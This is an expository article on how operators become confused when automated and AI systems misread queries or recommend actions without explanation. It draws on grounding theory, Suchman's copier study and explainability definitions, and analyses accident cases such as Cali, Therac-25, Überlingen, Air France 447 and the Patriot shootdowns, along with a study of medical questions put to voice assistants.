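# Operator confusion when an AI system misunderstands a query or cannot explain the action it recommends

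## How operators and machines come to understand each other

Operator confusion occurs when a person who runs or supervises a system cannot relate what the system displays or does to the situation, or relates it wrongly, and so cannot choose the next step well. Pilots, nurses, plant controllers and drivers question automated systems and act on their advice. Two failures in particular confuse them. The system may misread a query, which is anything an operator asks or tells it by speech, text, gesture or data entry to get information or action. Or it may recommend that the operator take an action without giving a reason the operator can use. The concepts for describing both failures come from the psychology of conversation, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and software engineering.

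In this invented example, an AI system misunderstands a question and then recommends an action without explaining it. A controller at a chemical plant sees a temperature warning on pump two and types "How long has pump two been running hot?" into the control-room assistant. The software treats this as a question about total running time and displays "19 hours", although the pump's bearing began to heat up only six minutes ago. A minute later, the assistant displays an instruction to switch to pump three, with no explanation. The controller reasons that a pump that has run hot since yesterday can wait a little longer, so she finishes the valve check she has already started, and the bearing seizes.

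She asked a sensible question, got an answer of the right form, drew a reasonable conclusion from it and never felt lost. By the definition above, she was still just as confused as an operator who is baffled by the screen. Her kind of confusion is harder to catch because nothing prompts her to ask again.

Designers also need to distinguish confusion from ignorance, distrust and overload, because mistaking one for another leads them to fix the wrong problem. A controller who knows that she does not know the bearing's temperature limit is ignorant, and she can look it up. One who understands the instruction and the reason for it but suspects a faulty sensor distrusts the system. One who could understand every message given enough time, but receives forty in a minute, is overloaded, and a longer explanation would add to her trouble. In practice these states overlap, since overload causes confusion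 and a few bad surprises cause distrust.

### Grounding

People in conversation constantly check, mostly without noticing, that they are being understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding, the process by which the parties try to reach a shared belief that they have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. In a recorded exchange they analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. Until he confirmed, he had uttered the question but had not yet succeeded in asking it. Her reply served as a clarification question, which a machine asks to settle what the operator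 meant.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than simply assuming success until they meet signs of trouble. An "uh huh" or unbroken attention provides some evidence, and a relevant next turn provides a good deal. If I ask a question and you give a fitting answer, I have reason to think you understood it. The answer "19 hours" misled the plant controller because it fit both the question she asked and the question the software processed, so it looked like evidence of understanding when it wasn't.

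People want more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of one man telling another when to meet at a restaurant. If he will be at the bar all evening anyway, he needs less assurance that the other got the time right. People also want more evidence when exact wording matters. In the British directory-enquiry calls that Clark and Brennan describe, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. Pilots and air traffic controllers have made this a rule, called read-back, in which the receiver repeats an instruction as understood so that the sender can correct it before anyone carries it out. If the assistant had displayed "Pump two has been running for 19 hours", the controller using it would have had a fair chance of spotting the missing word.

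One reason to design the shorter answer is that people prefer it. They try to minimise the joint effort of getting an utterance accepted, and what takes effort depends on the medium. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort face to face, but between two people at keyboards it is hard to time and may interrupt the other's typing. Text has the advantage of staying on the screen for review, though this helped the controller very little, since the text she could review was the misleading part.

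An utterance can fail at several levels. Clark and Brennan distinguish an addressee who did not notice it, one who noticed but did not hear it correctly, one who heard it correctly but did not understand it, and one who understood what the speaker meant. Clark's fuller scheme adds a failure that can occur even after understanding, when the addressee does not go on to do or consider what the utterance proposes. These levels apply in both directions between operator and machine.

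| The utterance was | Operator to system | System to operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | The microphone is off, and no query reaches the software | The instruction appears on a screen that nobody is watching |
| Not heard correctly | Speech recognition turns "fifteen" into "fifty" | The operator reads valve 14 as valve 41 |
| Not understood | The software treats "running hot" as "running" | The operator takes "isolate" to mean cutting the power, where the designers meant closing the pipework |
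| Not taken up | The software parses the request correctly but has no function for carrying it out | The operator knows what the instruction asks for and leaves it for later |

The two failures in the plant are in different rows of the table. The system misread the question, which was a failure of understanding. The controller understood the bare instruction to switch pumps, but the instruction failed at uptake because it gave her no reason to hurry. Improving only the language processing would have fixed the first failure but not the second.

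### Why machines miss the cues that people use

In the best-known study on this point, *Plans and Situated Actions* (the thesis behind her 1987 book), Suchman (1985) videotaped people using a large, fairly complicated photocopier for the first time. Xerox had attached a computer-based "expert help system" to teach them how to use it. According to Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, the thinking at the time was that if the user could not understand the machine, engineers would build a machine that understood the user.

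The help system asked the user about the originals and the copies she wanted. It used her answers to select a plan for the job, which it displayed as instructions, a few at a time. The last instruction on each display called for an action that a sensor could detect, such as closing a cover, and the sensor's signal brought up the next display. Before choosing that display, the system worked backwards from the end of the procedure to find the first step still undone. This often worked. When two users decided to run a job again with a reduced image, the system skipped the instructions whose results were still in place, and the users noticed nothing odd.

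The weakness came from the same design. Several instructions on a display might have no effect that a sensor could detect. If a user got one of those wrong but the last instruction right, the next display still appeared, and she naturally took this to mean that she had done everything correctly so far.

Suchman encouraged her subjects to work in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. She arranged the transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not register, what they did that it could register, what the machine did that the users could observe, and the designers' rationale. Almost everything that helped her understand the users' behaviour was in the first column. They read instructions aloud, pointed at parts and asked each other which thing was the cover. The machine received only a few sensor signals, and she compares this to viewing the users'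 behaviour "through a key-hole".

One breakdown recurs in her transcripts. Users read an instruction to close the "document cover" but closed the Bound Document Aid, the larger hinged assembly that included it. That returned the copier to its starting state, so the program displayed the earlier instruction to open the assembly. In conversation, a new utterance usually implies that the last one was understood, so one pair took the old instruction for a new one and for confirmation that they had closed the right part. Another user recognised the repeat, checked the steps, found them all done and concluded that the copier must be about to proceed by itself. She waited, but nothing happened. A human helper would have seen that they were closing the wrong part and told them. People also tend to reword an instruction when the listener has not understood it, whereas the copier could only display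 the same text again.

Suchman names two patterns of trouble. In a false alarm, the user finds an error where there is none. A pair who wanted five copies got one and thought they had failed, but the copier was meant to make a single unbound master first and copy the rest from it. Since no sensor registered a fault, the display offered no remedy. On a garden path, the user makes a real error and the machine's response masks it, as happened to the plant controller with her nineteen hours. In Suchman's example, a user who was asked to load all the pages of a document loaded only one, got four copies of it, and replaced it with the second page. The sensor registered this as the first page still in the tray. The display then showed an instruction to remove the original, which she read as a description of what she had just done.

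Suchman's study of one copier closely analyses particular sessions rather than measuring rates, so it shows how such breakdowns come about but not how common they are. Her machine also could not process ordinary language, as current systems can, but her argument depends on access to the user's circumstances. People can repair misunderstandings from very little evidence. In a consultation she quotes, a doctor asks a patient about palpitations, the patient replies that his feet swell sometimes, and the doctor realises that he has not understood the word and explains it. The doctor could do this because the reply was audibly off the point. The plant assistant received one typed line. It had no record of which warning the controller was looking at, and it could not see her turning back to her valve check when she should have been reaching for the pump controls. Better parsing narrows the gap,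 and so would feeding the assistant the active alarm, but a system whose inputs leave out the operator's situation will still miss cues that a colleague in the room would catch.

### Mental models, situation awareness and surprise

A mental model is the operator's picture of how a system behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. The pair who wanted five copies had a mistaken model, in which the copier produced the finished job in one pass, so a normal event looked to them like a fault.

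Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a system working with people needs some approximation of the person's task and goals, and of the person's model of the system itself. Explaining then means reconciling that second model with how the system really works. An explanation therefore has to suit the listener, just as a physician explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to a colleague. It also requires a shared vocabulary, which is a problem for systems that learn internal representations with no ready translation into human terms. According to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), if a system keeps learning after people have been trained to use it, its behaviour also drifts away from the model they were taught.

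While a mental model is standing knowledge, situation awareness is an operator's picture of the present moment. Mica Endsley's account of it, the standard one in human factors, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next. The plant controller perceived the temperature warning but misunderstood it. She believed the heat was nineteen hours old, and so she wrongly projected that the pump would last the afternoon. Uncertainty can enter at each level. Drawing on Endsley's work, the National Academies committee distinguishes doubt about the data (such as a missing or conflicting sensor reading), about how an algorithm has classified the data, about the forecast, and about whether the chosen action will have the desired result. If an assistant displays "80% confident", the operator has to guess which of these the figure describes.

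Human-factors researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its operator did not expect. A common cause is mode error. A mode is a state in which a system interprets input by a particular set of rules, and a mode error happens when the operator acts on the rules of a different mode. Examples include a driver pressing the accelerator with the gearbox in neutral and a nurse typing 10, meaning milligrams, into a pump set to millilitres. Because the action would have been right in the mode the person had in mind, it can feel correct until they see the result. Investigators have found mode errors in aircraft and ship accidents.

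Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews in the newly automated cockpits of the 1980s, reported that pilots kept asking three questions about their equipment: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? These questions still concisely summarize what an operator needs to know. To answer the first and third, the operator needs a description of what the system is doing now and a prediction based on it. To answer the second, the operator needs a reason, and a good one also corrects their mental model of the system for next time.

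The National Academies committee similarly distinguishes display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, from explainability, which provides the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation afterwards. The committee expects operators under time pressure to decide mainly from the display, with explanations mainly improving their mental models for later. When operators have time to read, in its view, both can affect the decision at hand. Some researchers argue that people in demanding military settings have no attention to spare for evaluating a system, so their understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or debriefings afterwards. The committee treats the question as open. Much probably depends on the length of the explanation. The controller could have read a reason such as "Bearing temperature rising two degrees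 a minute" in the time it took her to read the instruction.

### Interpretability, transparency and explainability

Writers on artificial intelligence use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives workable definitions. Interpretability is a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is active and covers anything the model does to clarify its internal workings. A model is transparent if it is understandable by itself.

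How understandable a system is depends on who is using it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that an object falling off a table is a fully transparent event, but how well an observer understands it depends on how much physics she knows. Similarly, a short list of decision rules that is transparent to the engineer who wrote it may be useless to a nurse on a night shift. The National Academies committee uses "transparency" more broadly, to mean the understandability and predictability of the whole system, with explainability as one component. A contract that asks only for a "transparent" system could therefore mean one whose workings are visible or one that is understandable and predictable.

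Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do in terms that can be checked, have a definition of explainability that includes the person the explanation is for. Larissa Chazette and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates it alongside competing definitions. Under their definition, a system S is explainable if and only if an entity E, by giving information I, enables an addressee A to understand an aspect X of S in a context C.

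In the plant, S is the assistant, X is its recommendation to switch pumps, A is the controller, and C is a control room with a live alarm and a half-finished valve check. The information, I, might be the rate at which the temperature is rising. E could be the assistant, but the definition also allows a colleague or a second program. If A were a maintenance engineer and C were the following morning, different information would work, perhaps a full temperature log. A system is therefore explainable only about a particular thing, to particular people, under particular conditions. An explainability requirement makes such a claim testable by stating what the system must explain, to whom, when and how well.

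The definitions differ in ways that matter to anyone checking compliance. An earlier one, by Köhl and colleagues, requires the explanation to work for any representative of a target group, which suits a system with many users. Another adds a goal the explanation must serve. Leue and colleagues require only that the information contribute to understanding, rather than enable it. They argue that a single piece of information is seldom enough for understanding. But they also require the information to be provably correct and its contribution to be measurable.

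That last addition fills a gap, because the 2021 definition as worded does not separately require the information to be true. An assessor who tests only whether operators come away satisfied will not detect whether an explanation was true, even if "understand" arguably implies truth already. Proof, though, is a demanding standard. Leue and colleagues want explanations derived from provably correct models of the system and its context, and they concede that a completely correct model of the context is a problem. Even a provably correct model of the system may be out of reach if the system is built on deep learning, whose workings the National Academies committee describes as inherently hard for people to understand. A more modest standard is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the output.

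### From missing information to a wrong action

Together, these concepts suggest a causal chain. The operator does not know that the system misread her query, or does not know why it recommends an action. She then has a wrong model of the situation, or none, so she delays, takes a wrong action or complies blindly.

The plant controller delayed, but with the same false belief she might have spent her time looking for a slow fault in the cooling supply. She might also have switched pumps at once just because the system recommended it, which would have saved the bearing that day. But an operator who complies without a reason will also comply when a sensor has failed or when pump three is dismantled for maintenance. Accepting a system's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Nobody can distinguish blind compliance from good judgement until the advice is bad.

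The chain is a hypothesis, and any step in it may fail to hold. A controller with twenty years on the site may hear that the bearing is failing and need no explanation. A wrong belief does no harm if the right belief would have led to the same action. Designers ought to worry most about the step they hope to use, because supplying the missing information may not correct the operator's mental model. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations carried a risk of over-reliance even when they contained no meaningful new information. A reason on the screen might thus stop an operator from hesitating but leave her complying blindly, with more confidence than before.

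## Reading accident reports for the point where the exchange failed

Accident investigators can gather evidence about confused operators that few other people can obtain, such as cockpit recordings, computer memory and sworn testimony. Their reports are therefore a good place to check whether missing information really led an operator to a wrong action. But investigators write mainly to establish causes, so anyone drafting explainability requirements has to pick the exchange between operator and machine out of everything else. Four questions, taken in order, do this:

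1. What did the operator ask or need to know?
2. What did the machine return?
3. What did the operator conclude?
4. What information would have changed the decision?

The first question covers speech, keyboard entries, and anything the operator needed to know but had no way of asking the machine. For the second, the reader should copy the exact words and numbers on the display, because the operator could not see the meaning that experts later worked out. The answer to the third usually comes from what the operator said or did next, and the reader should note whether she stated her belief or the investigators inferred it. The answer to the fourth is a guess about something that did not happen, and it is useful only if the system or its designers had the information at the time and the operator could have taken it in before she had to act.

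When an accident involves several people, each needs a separate set of answers. In *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) rebuilt the timeline of a mid-air collision from the perspectives of both crews and the radar controller. Like Suchman's four columns for the photocopier sessions, this separation keeps readers from assuming that one party knew what only another could see.

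The reader should also record causes unrelated to the exchange, because someone looking for confusion will tend to find it everywhere. Leveson and Turner (1993) warn in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake.

The five cases below involve conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, rather than machine learning. Robotaxis, whose software does learn from data, have also had incidents. Exchanges with a learning system could fail in the same ways as those below. Investigators of these five cases could usually find the rule that produced the machine's response, but that may be impossible with a deep-learning system.

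### American Airlines 965: an entry that selected the wrong beacon

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. Of the 163 people aboard, 159 died. Cali lies in a long valley between mountains. Its controller had no radar, so he knew the plane's position only from what the crew told him. The official account is the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's civil aviation authority.

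The pilots navigated mainly with the flight management system, a computer that stores navigation data and can fly the aircraft along a route they enter. Their trouble began when the captain and the controller misunderstood each other. At 21:34:59 the controller cleared them to the Cali beacon and asked them to report passing Tulua, an earlier beacon. The captain read this back as a clearance "direct" to Cali, and the controller confirmed it. But when a pilot entered a direct route, the software deleted every waypoint in between, so Tulua disappeared from the display. The controller had confirmed the read-back without learning how the captain would act on it.

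At 21:36:31 the controller offered a different runway, which the crew could approach straight in. The flight was running late, and the pilots accepted after a four-second discussion. They now had to find the new chart, reprogram the computer and descend faster. A minute later the captain asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway, and the controller agreed.

One of the pilots then entered "R", the letter printed for Rozo on the approach chart. The system listed twelve beacons, nearest first, and Rozo was not among them. Colombia had assigned R to both Rozo and a beacon in Bogotá called Romeo. The database could not hold duplicates, so the company that compiled it, which had also supplied the chart, gave the letter to the beacon serving the larger city. A pilot could call up Rozo only by typing its full name. The pilot selected the top entry, as anyone expecting the nearest R to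 be Rozo would, and the aircraft turned left towards Romeo, 132 miles away, while still descending.

At first the pilots thought they had selected Rozo. At 21:38:49 the first officer asked where they were, and soon after, the captain wondered aloud what had happened. They now knew they were confused, but they tried to resolve the confusion by searching the same computer for Tulua, which was already behind them. After about a minute on the wrong heading, they turned back towards the runway, which put a mountain in their path. The ground-proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15, and the cockpit recording ended 13 seconds later.

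A label such as "Romeo, Bogotá, 132 miles" might have changed the decision. The system held that information, and a pilot could have read it in a second or two. But when investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the display did show a white dashed line pointing off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the new course. The airline also required pilots to verify such an entry and get the other pilot's approval. The system would have met the requirement "the system shall display the selected course before execution." To prevent the error, the requirement would have had to be that a hurried pilot notices when the course leads somewhere he didn't intend.

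The controller had a chance to catch the problem too. The captain's later requests made no sense to him, but he spoke limited English, so he restated the clearance and asked for the plane's position. He told investigators that he would have challenged the pilots if they had spoken Spanish.

Aeronautica Civil listed four probable causes, all concerning the crew: poor planning and use of automation, failing to abandon the approach, losing track of their position, and failing to return to basic radio navigation. The contributing factors included the deletion of waypoints, the mismatched names, the crew's haste, and the speedbrakes. The pilots had extended these wing panels to descend faster and did not retract them when they tried to climb. An initial study found that retracting them one second into the climb could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact, perhaps high enough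 to clear the trees and save the passengers despite the pilots' misunderstanding of the letter R.

### Therac-25: a code that explained nothing

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger beam, because the equipment that shaped the X-rays absorbed most of it. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients.

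Leveson and Turner describe the accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the most detail. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. She was so practised that she finished editing before the software had completed its set-up. The software used her correction to position the equipment but not to set the beam, and did not check whether the two matched.

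The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The only explanation she had was "dose input 2", on a sheet attached to the machine. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

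The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second pulse hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator learned of this only when he pounded on the door. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations of the accident gave doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died of complications five months later.

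The operator needed to know whether the patient had received his dose. She couldn't tell from the code, and the rest of the display clearly but wrongly indicated that he had received almost none of it and that the problem was minor. She reasonably concluded that she should give him the remainder. Translating the code into plain English would have helped little, since "dose too high or too low" beside a reading of 6 out of 202 suggests that the dose was too low. She needed a warning that the reading itself was unreliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted after one accident that the software did not warn operators when radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose.

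Operators had also learned to ignore such messages. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In July 1985 an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, saw the message "H-tilt" and a reading of "no dose", and pressed "P" repeatedly until the machine locked her out. AECL later estimated that the patient, who died of her cancer that November, had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators told AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction, but the company only reduced the number of retries allowed from five to three.

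Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error with another patient, and "Malfunction 54" appeared again. This time the intercom was working, and she ran into the room after hearing a loud noise and her patient moaning. Of the episodes in the five cases, this one comes closest to testing the fourth question, because the code was the same but she had more information and made a different decision. However, she also remembered the first accident, which may have influenced her. She did not press "P" again, but the first pulse had already delivered a fatal overdose, and the patient died on 1 May.

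No message displayed after the first pulse could have undone it. AECL's earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its separate protective circuits shut the machine down and blew fuses without hurting anyone. AECL left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. It also told the Tyler physicist that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had learned of an earlier one in Hamilton. Leveson and Turner point out that coding errors like this one rarely caused computer-related accidents, and that most came from requirements that left out some condition or state of the system.

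### Überlingen: two opposite orders

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

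At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller saw that the two aircraft were converging and told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, their TCAS unit issued an order to climb. One pilot pointed out that the order was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction at 21:35:03, and the crew kept descending. Meanwhile, the Boeing crew was also descending, following an order from their own TCAS unit. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's unit issued an order for a steeper climb, and eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

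The Tupolev crew needed to know which order to obey. TCAS had given them a command with no explanation. The controller had given them an instruction, mentioned crossing traffic, and could presumably see both aircraft on radar. They concluded that he knew better, but he did not know that TCAS had given either crew an order. It would have helped them most to know that the Boeing's crew had also been told to descend, but a message such as "other aircraft descending" would have had to reach them while they were already managing a conflict, with half a minute left.

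The BFU recommended a rule that crews obey a TCAS order at once, without waiting for an explanation, and tell the controller what they are doing. It argued that a crew who stopped to clarify the situation might not have enough time left to avoid the other aircraft. On this view, operators still need to understand why a TCAS order takes priority over the controller's instructions, but they have to learn this in training.

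Crews in 2002 did not have such a clear rule. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the final report, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, international regulations on responding to such orders were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. Investigators most often criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, which accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. The controller was working alone that night while technicians were servicing the radar and telephone systems.

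### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when things got worse

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. At 02:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose.

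The stall warning sounded briefly at first, then continuously for 54 seconds from 02:10:51. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled because the software treated its measurements of the wings' angle, which it needed to trigger the warning, as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose, the angle measurements became valid again and the warning returned. The warning could also stop when he did the wrong thing. Suchman's photocopier users were misled in a similar but milder way when the next instruction appeared after they had made a mistake.

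The flight director also showed the pilots where to point the nose, using a pair of bars on their displays. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up. They recommend an action without giving a reason or showing that the data behind them may be bad. The BEA thought the bars might have led the crew to believe their actions were correct, but it could not establish how far the pilot was following them.

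The crew needed to know what the aircraft was doing and which instruments they could trust. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning aloud. When the captain returned, they told him that they had lost control and did not understand what was happening. The aircraft crashed at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The computers had detected that the airspeed measurements disagreed, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. A message that the airspeed was unreliable might have led the crew to the right procedure early. Later, they needed to know that the stall warning had stopped because it lacked valid data, not because the stall was over.

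The BEA also blamed the icing of the probes, the crew's lack of training in flying manually at high altitude, and the surprise that disrupted their teamwork. A pilot who has rarely heard a stall warning in training may not recognise it, whatever the display shows.

### The Patriot shootdowns: an order that fired a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal account by the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns. In 1992 he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

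The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. They needed to know what the object was and how likely the classification was to be correct. The system gave them only the classification, which the Army had trained them to trust.

After that, commanders had units put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the units under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes the interceptor found no missile at the expected location and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

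This exchange failed twice. The system reported a false track without giving the operators any way to question it, and then it treated an order to prepare as an order to fire. The second failure was a mode error, because the director's order would have been safe in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each shot. Either he did not know which mode the units were in or he forgot under pressure. A message reading "automatic mode: launchers will fire when ready" would have shown him the consequence before he gave the order, assuming he saw it and his headquarters received the units' status.

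Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army. After the 1991 Gulf War, it cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews, while encouraging them to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills. He notes that in later tests, operators still made similar errors when they met situations they had not trained for.

### How often confusion passes without an accident

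All five cases were investigated because people died, so they cannot show how common such confusion is. The pilots whom Earl Wiener heard asking what their equipment was doing presumably landed safely on nearly all of those flights. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before its first serious accident. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, but that is a rate of wrong shots rather than of confusion, since a confused crew can still hit the right target.

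Reporting systems miss most of the milder events. A US government study cited by Leveson and Turner found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Finding out how often operators misread a system therefore requires observing them in ordinary work.

Even a well-known accident may leave a poor record of the exchange. The 757's flight recorder did not store what the pilots typed into the flight management system, so the investigators could not tell which of them had entered "R". They recommended that recorders capture such entries. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole, so the public knows little about how AECL developed the software. Witnesses' accounts change too. The Cali controller first told investigators that he had had no language difficulties with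 the crew, and described his doubts about the crew's requests only when asked specifically about language.

### Hindsight bias and the missing explanation

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read short accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those told an outcome judged it more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

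An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, saying he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The Cali investigators showed the same bias when they wrote that few cues were available to tell the pilots that the speedbrakes were extended, and in the next sentence that the pilots should have noticed that they were. Elsewhere they took more care to see the flight as the captain saw it. They observed that confusion about the flight management system usually clears up if a pilot keeps working at it, so he had some reason to keep trying.

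The choice of words can decide in advance who gets blamed. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, while neither does much to hold the organisation accountable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Boeing 757-223*, attributes the Cali accident to crew error, although the Colombian investigators had also named the software's deletion of waypoints and its naming of beacons as contributing factors. An explainability requirement based on the summary alone would probably miss both factors.

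The fourth question is the most prone to hindsight bias, because a reader who knows about the mountain can easily pick out the one fact that would have saved the aircraft. The crew had that fact mixed in with dozens of others, or would have had to ask for it. Readers can guard against this bias by answering the first three questions in time order before reading the investigators' conclusions, and by testing the proposed message against uneventful days. A Therac-25 that displayed "possible overdose" at every dose-rate malfunction might have done so 40 times in a day, and its operators would soon have ignored that message too.

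An operator who gets the right information may also fail to use it. The airline had taught nearly all its pilots about a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, in which the crew hit a mountain while trying to resolve their confusion with the flight management system, and the Cali pilots had probably taken that course. Their flight plan also warned of critical terrain during the descent. These warnings were general and given in advance. A specific warning at the moment of the error might have worked better, but the accident records don't show whether it would have, so the last column of the table gives the main reason to doubt each proposed remedy.

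| Case | Deaths | Type of failure | Information that might have changed the decision | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines 965, 1995 | 159 | Misread input | The selected beacon's name, city and distance | The map already showed the wrong direction |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | At least 3 | Unexplained message, with a false dose reading | A warning that the dose reading was unreliable | The first pulse could be fatal |
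| Überlingen, 2002 | 71 | Conflicting commands | The other crew's order to descend, or a clear rule on which order to obey | The crew had about half a minute |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 | Intermittent warning and unexplained commands | A message that the airspeed was unreliable, and the reason the warning stopped | The crew did not respond to a 54-second warning |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Unexplained classification, then a mode error | The confidence of the classification, and a notice that ready launchers would fire | The Army had taught crews to trust the system |

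## Measuring how often present AI systems misread people

To count how often systems misread people in ordinary use, a researcher has to know what each person meant. Experimenters solve this by giving each participant a written situation with a known right answer. Researchers who study logs of real conversations are studying people with real needs, but have to guess those needs from what users typed. Simulations provide thousands of conversations with known intentions, but a program plays the user.

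Most of these studies concern members of the public using general-purpose chatbots. The rates would probably differ in a control room, because a trained plant controller asks narrower questions in a vocabulary that designers can anticipate. The points in an exchange where information is lost are more likely than the rates to be the same.

### Medical questions to voice assistants

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had 54 adults consult Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. Each participant read a scenario, such as having a headache while taking a blood thinner, and then questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. The researchers then asked what the participant would do, and an internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

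Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks (43%). Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have harmed a patient, including 27 that could have been fatal. Potentially harmful actions occurred in only 12% of all tasks, because there was no action to rate when participants gave up.

Siri, which participants trusted most, had the best completion rate but also led to the most potential harm, so a hospital could not have identified the safest assistant from completion rates alone. Participants using Siri failed to settle on an action in only 22% of tasks, but 21% of tasks ended in a potentially harmful action. With Alexa, they failed to settle on an action in 92% of tasks, and 1% ended in a potentially harmful one.

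One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. labeled "chronic back pain". The participant concluded that it was safe to drink until 10 p.m. The reply, like the plant controller's "19 hours", resembled an answer closely enough to be mistaken for one.

The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. Yet in 24 of the 44, the participant had begun with a complete and correct query, which some simplified when the first attempt failed. One described a man who held his chest and fell down, but Siri garbled the words. The participant then asked only what to do if a man falls, and got first-aid advice for falls. A fair measure has to follow the whole series of attempts, because someone who scored only the final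 exchange would see a reasonable answer to an incomplete question and blame the user.

Siri also displayed the words it had recognised, which participants liked, but Bickmore and colleagues concluded that this was not enough to prevent harmful errors. Such a display lets users check the transcription but not how the system interpreted it.

These figures are out of date, and they were rough even when they were collected. The sample was small, the researchers admit that they wrote tasks beyond the assistants' abilities, and they excluded non-native speakers of English because the assistants had misrecognised them so often in a pilot. In a workplace where some staff are non-native speakers, the same exclusion would leave out one of the main things to measure.

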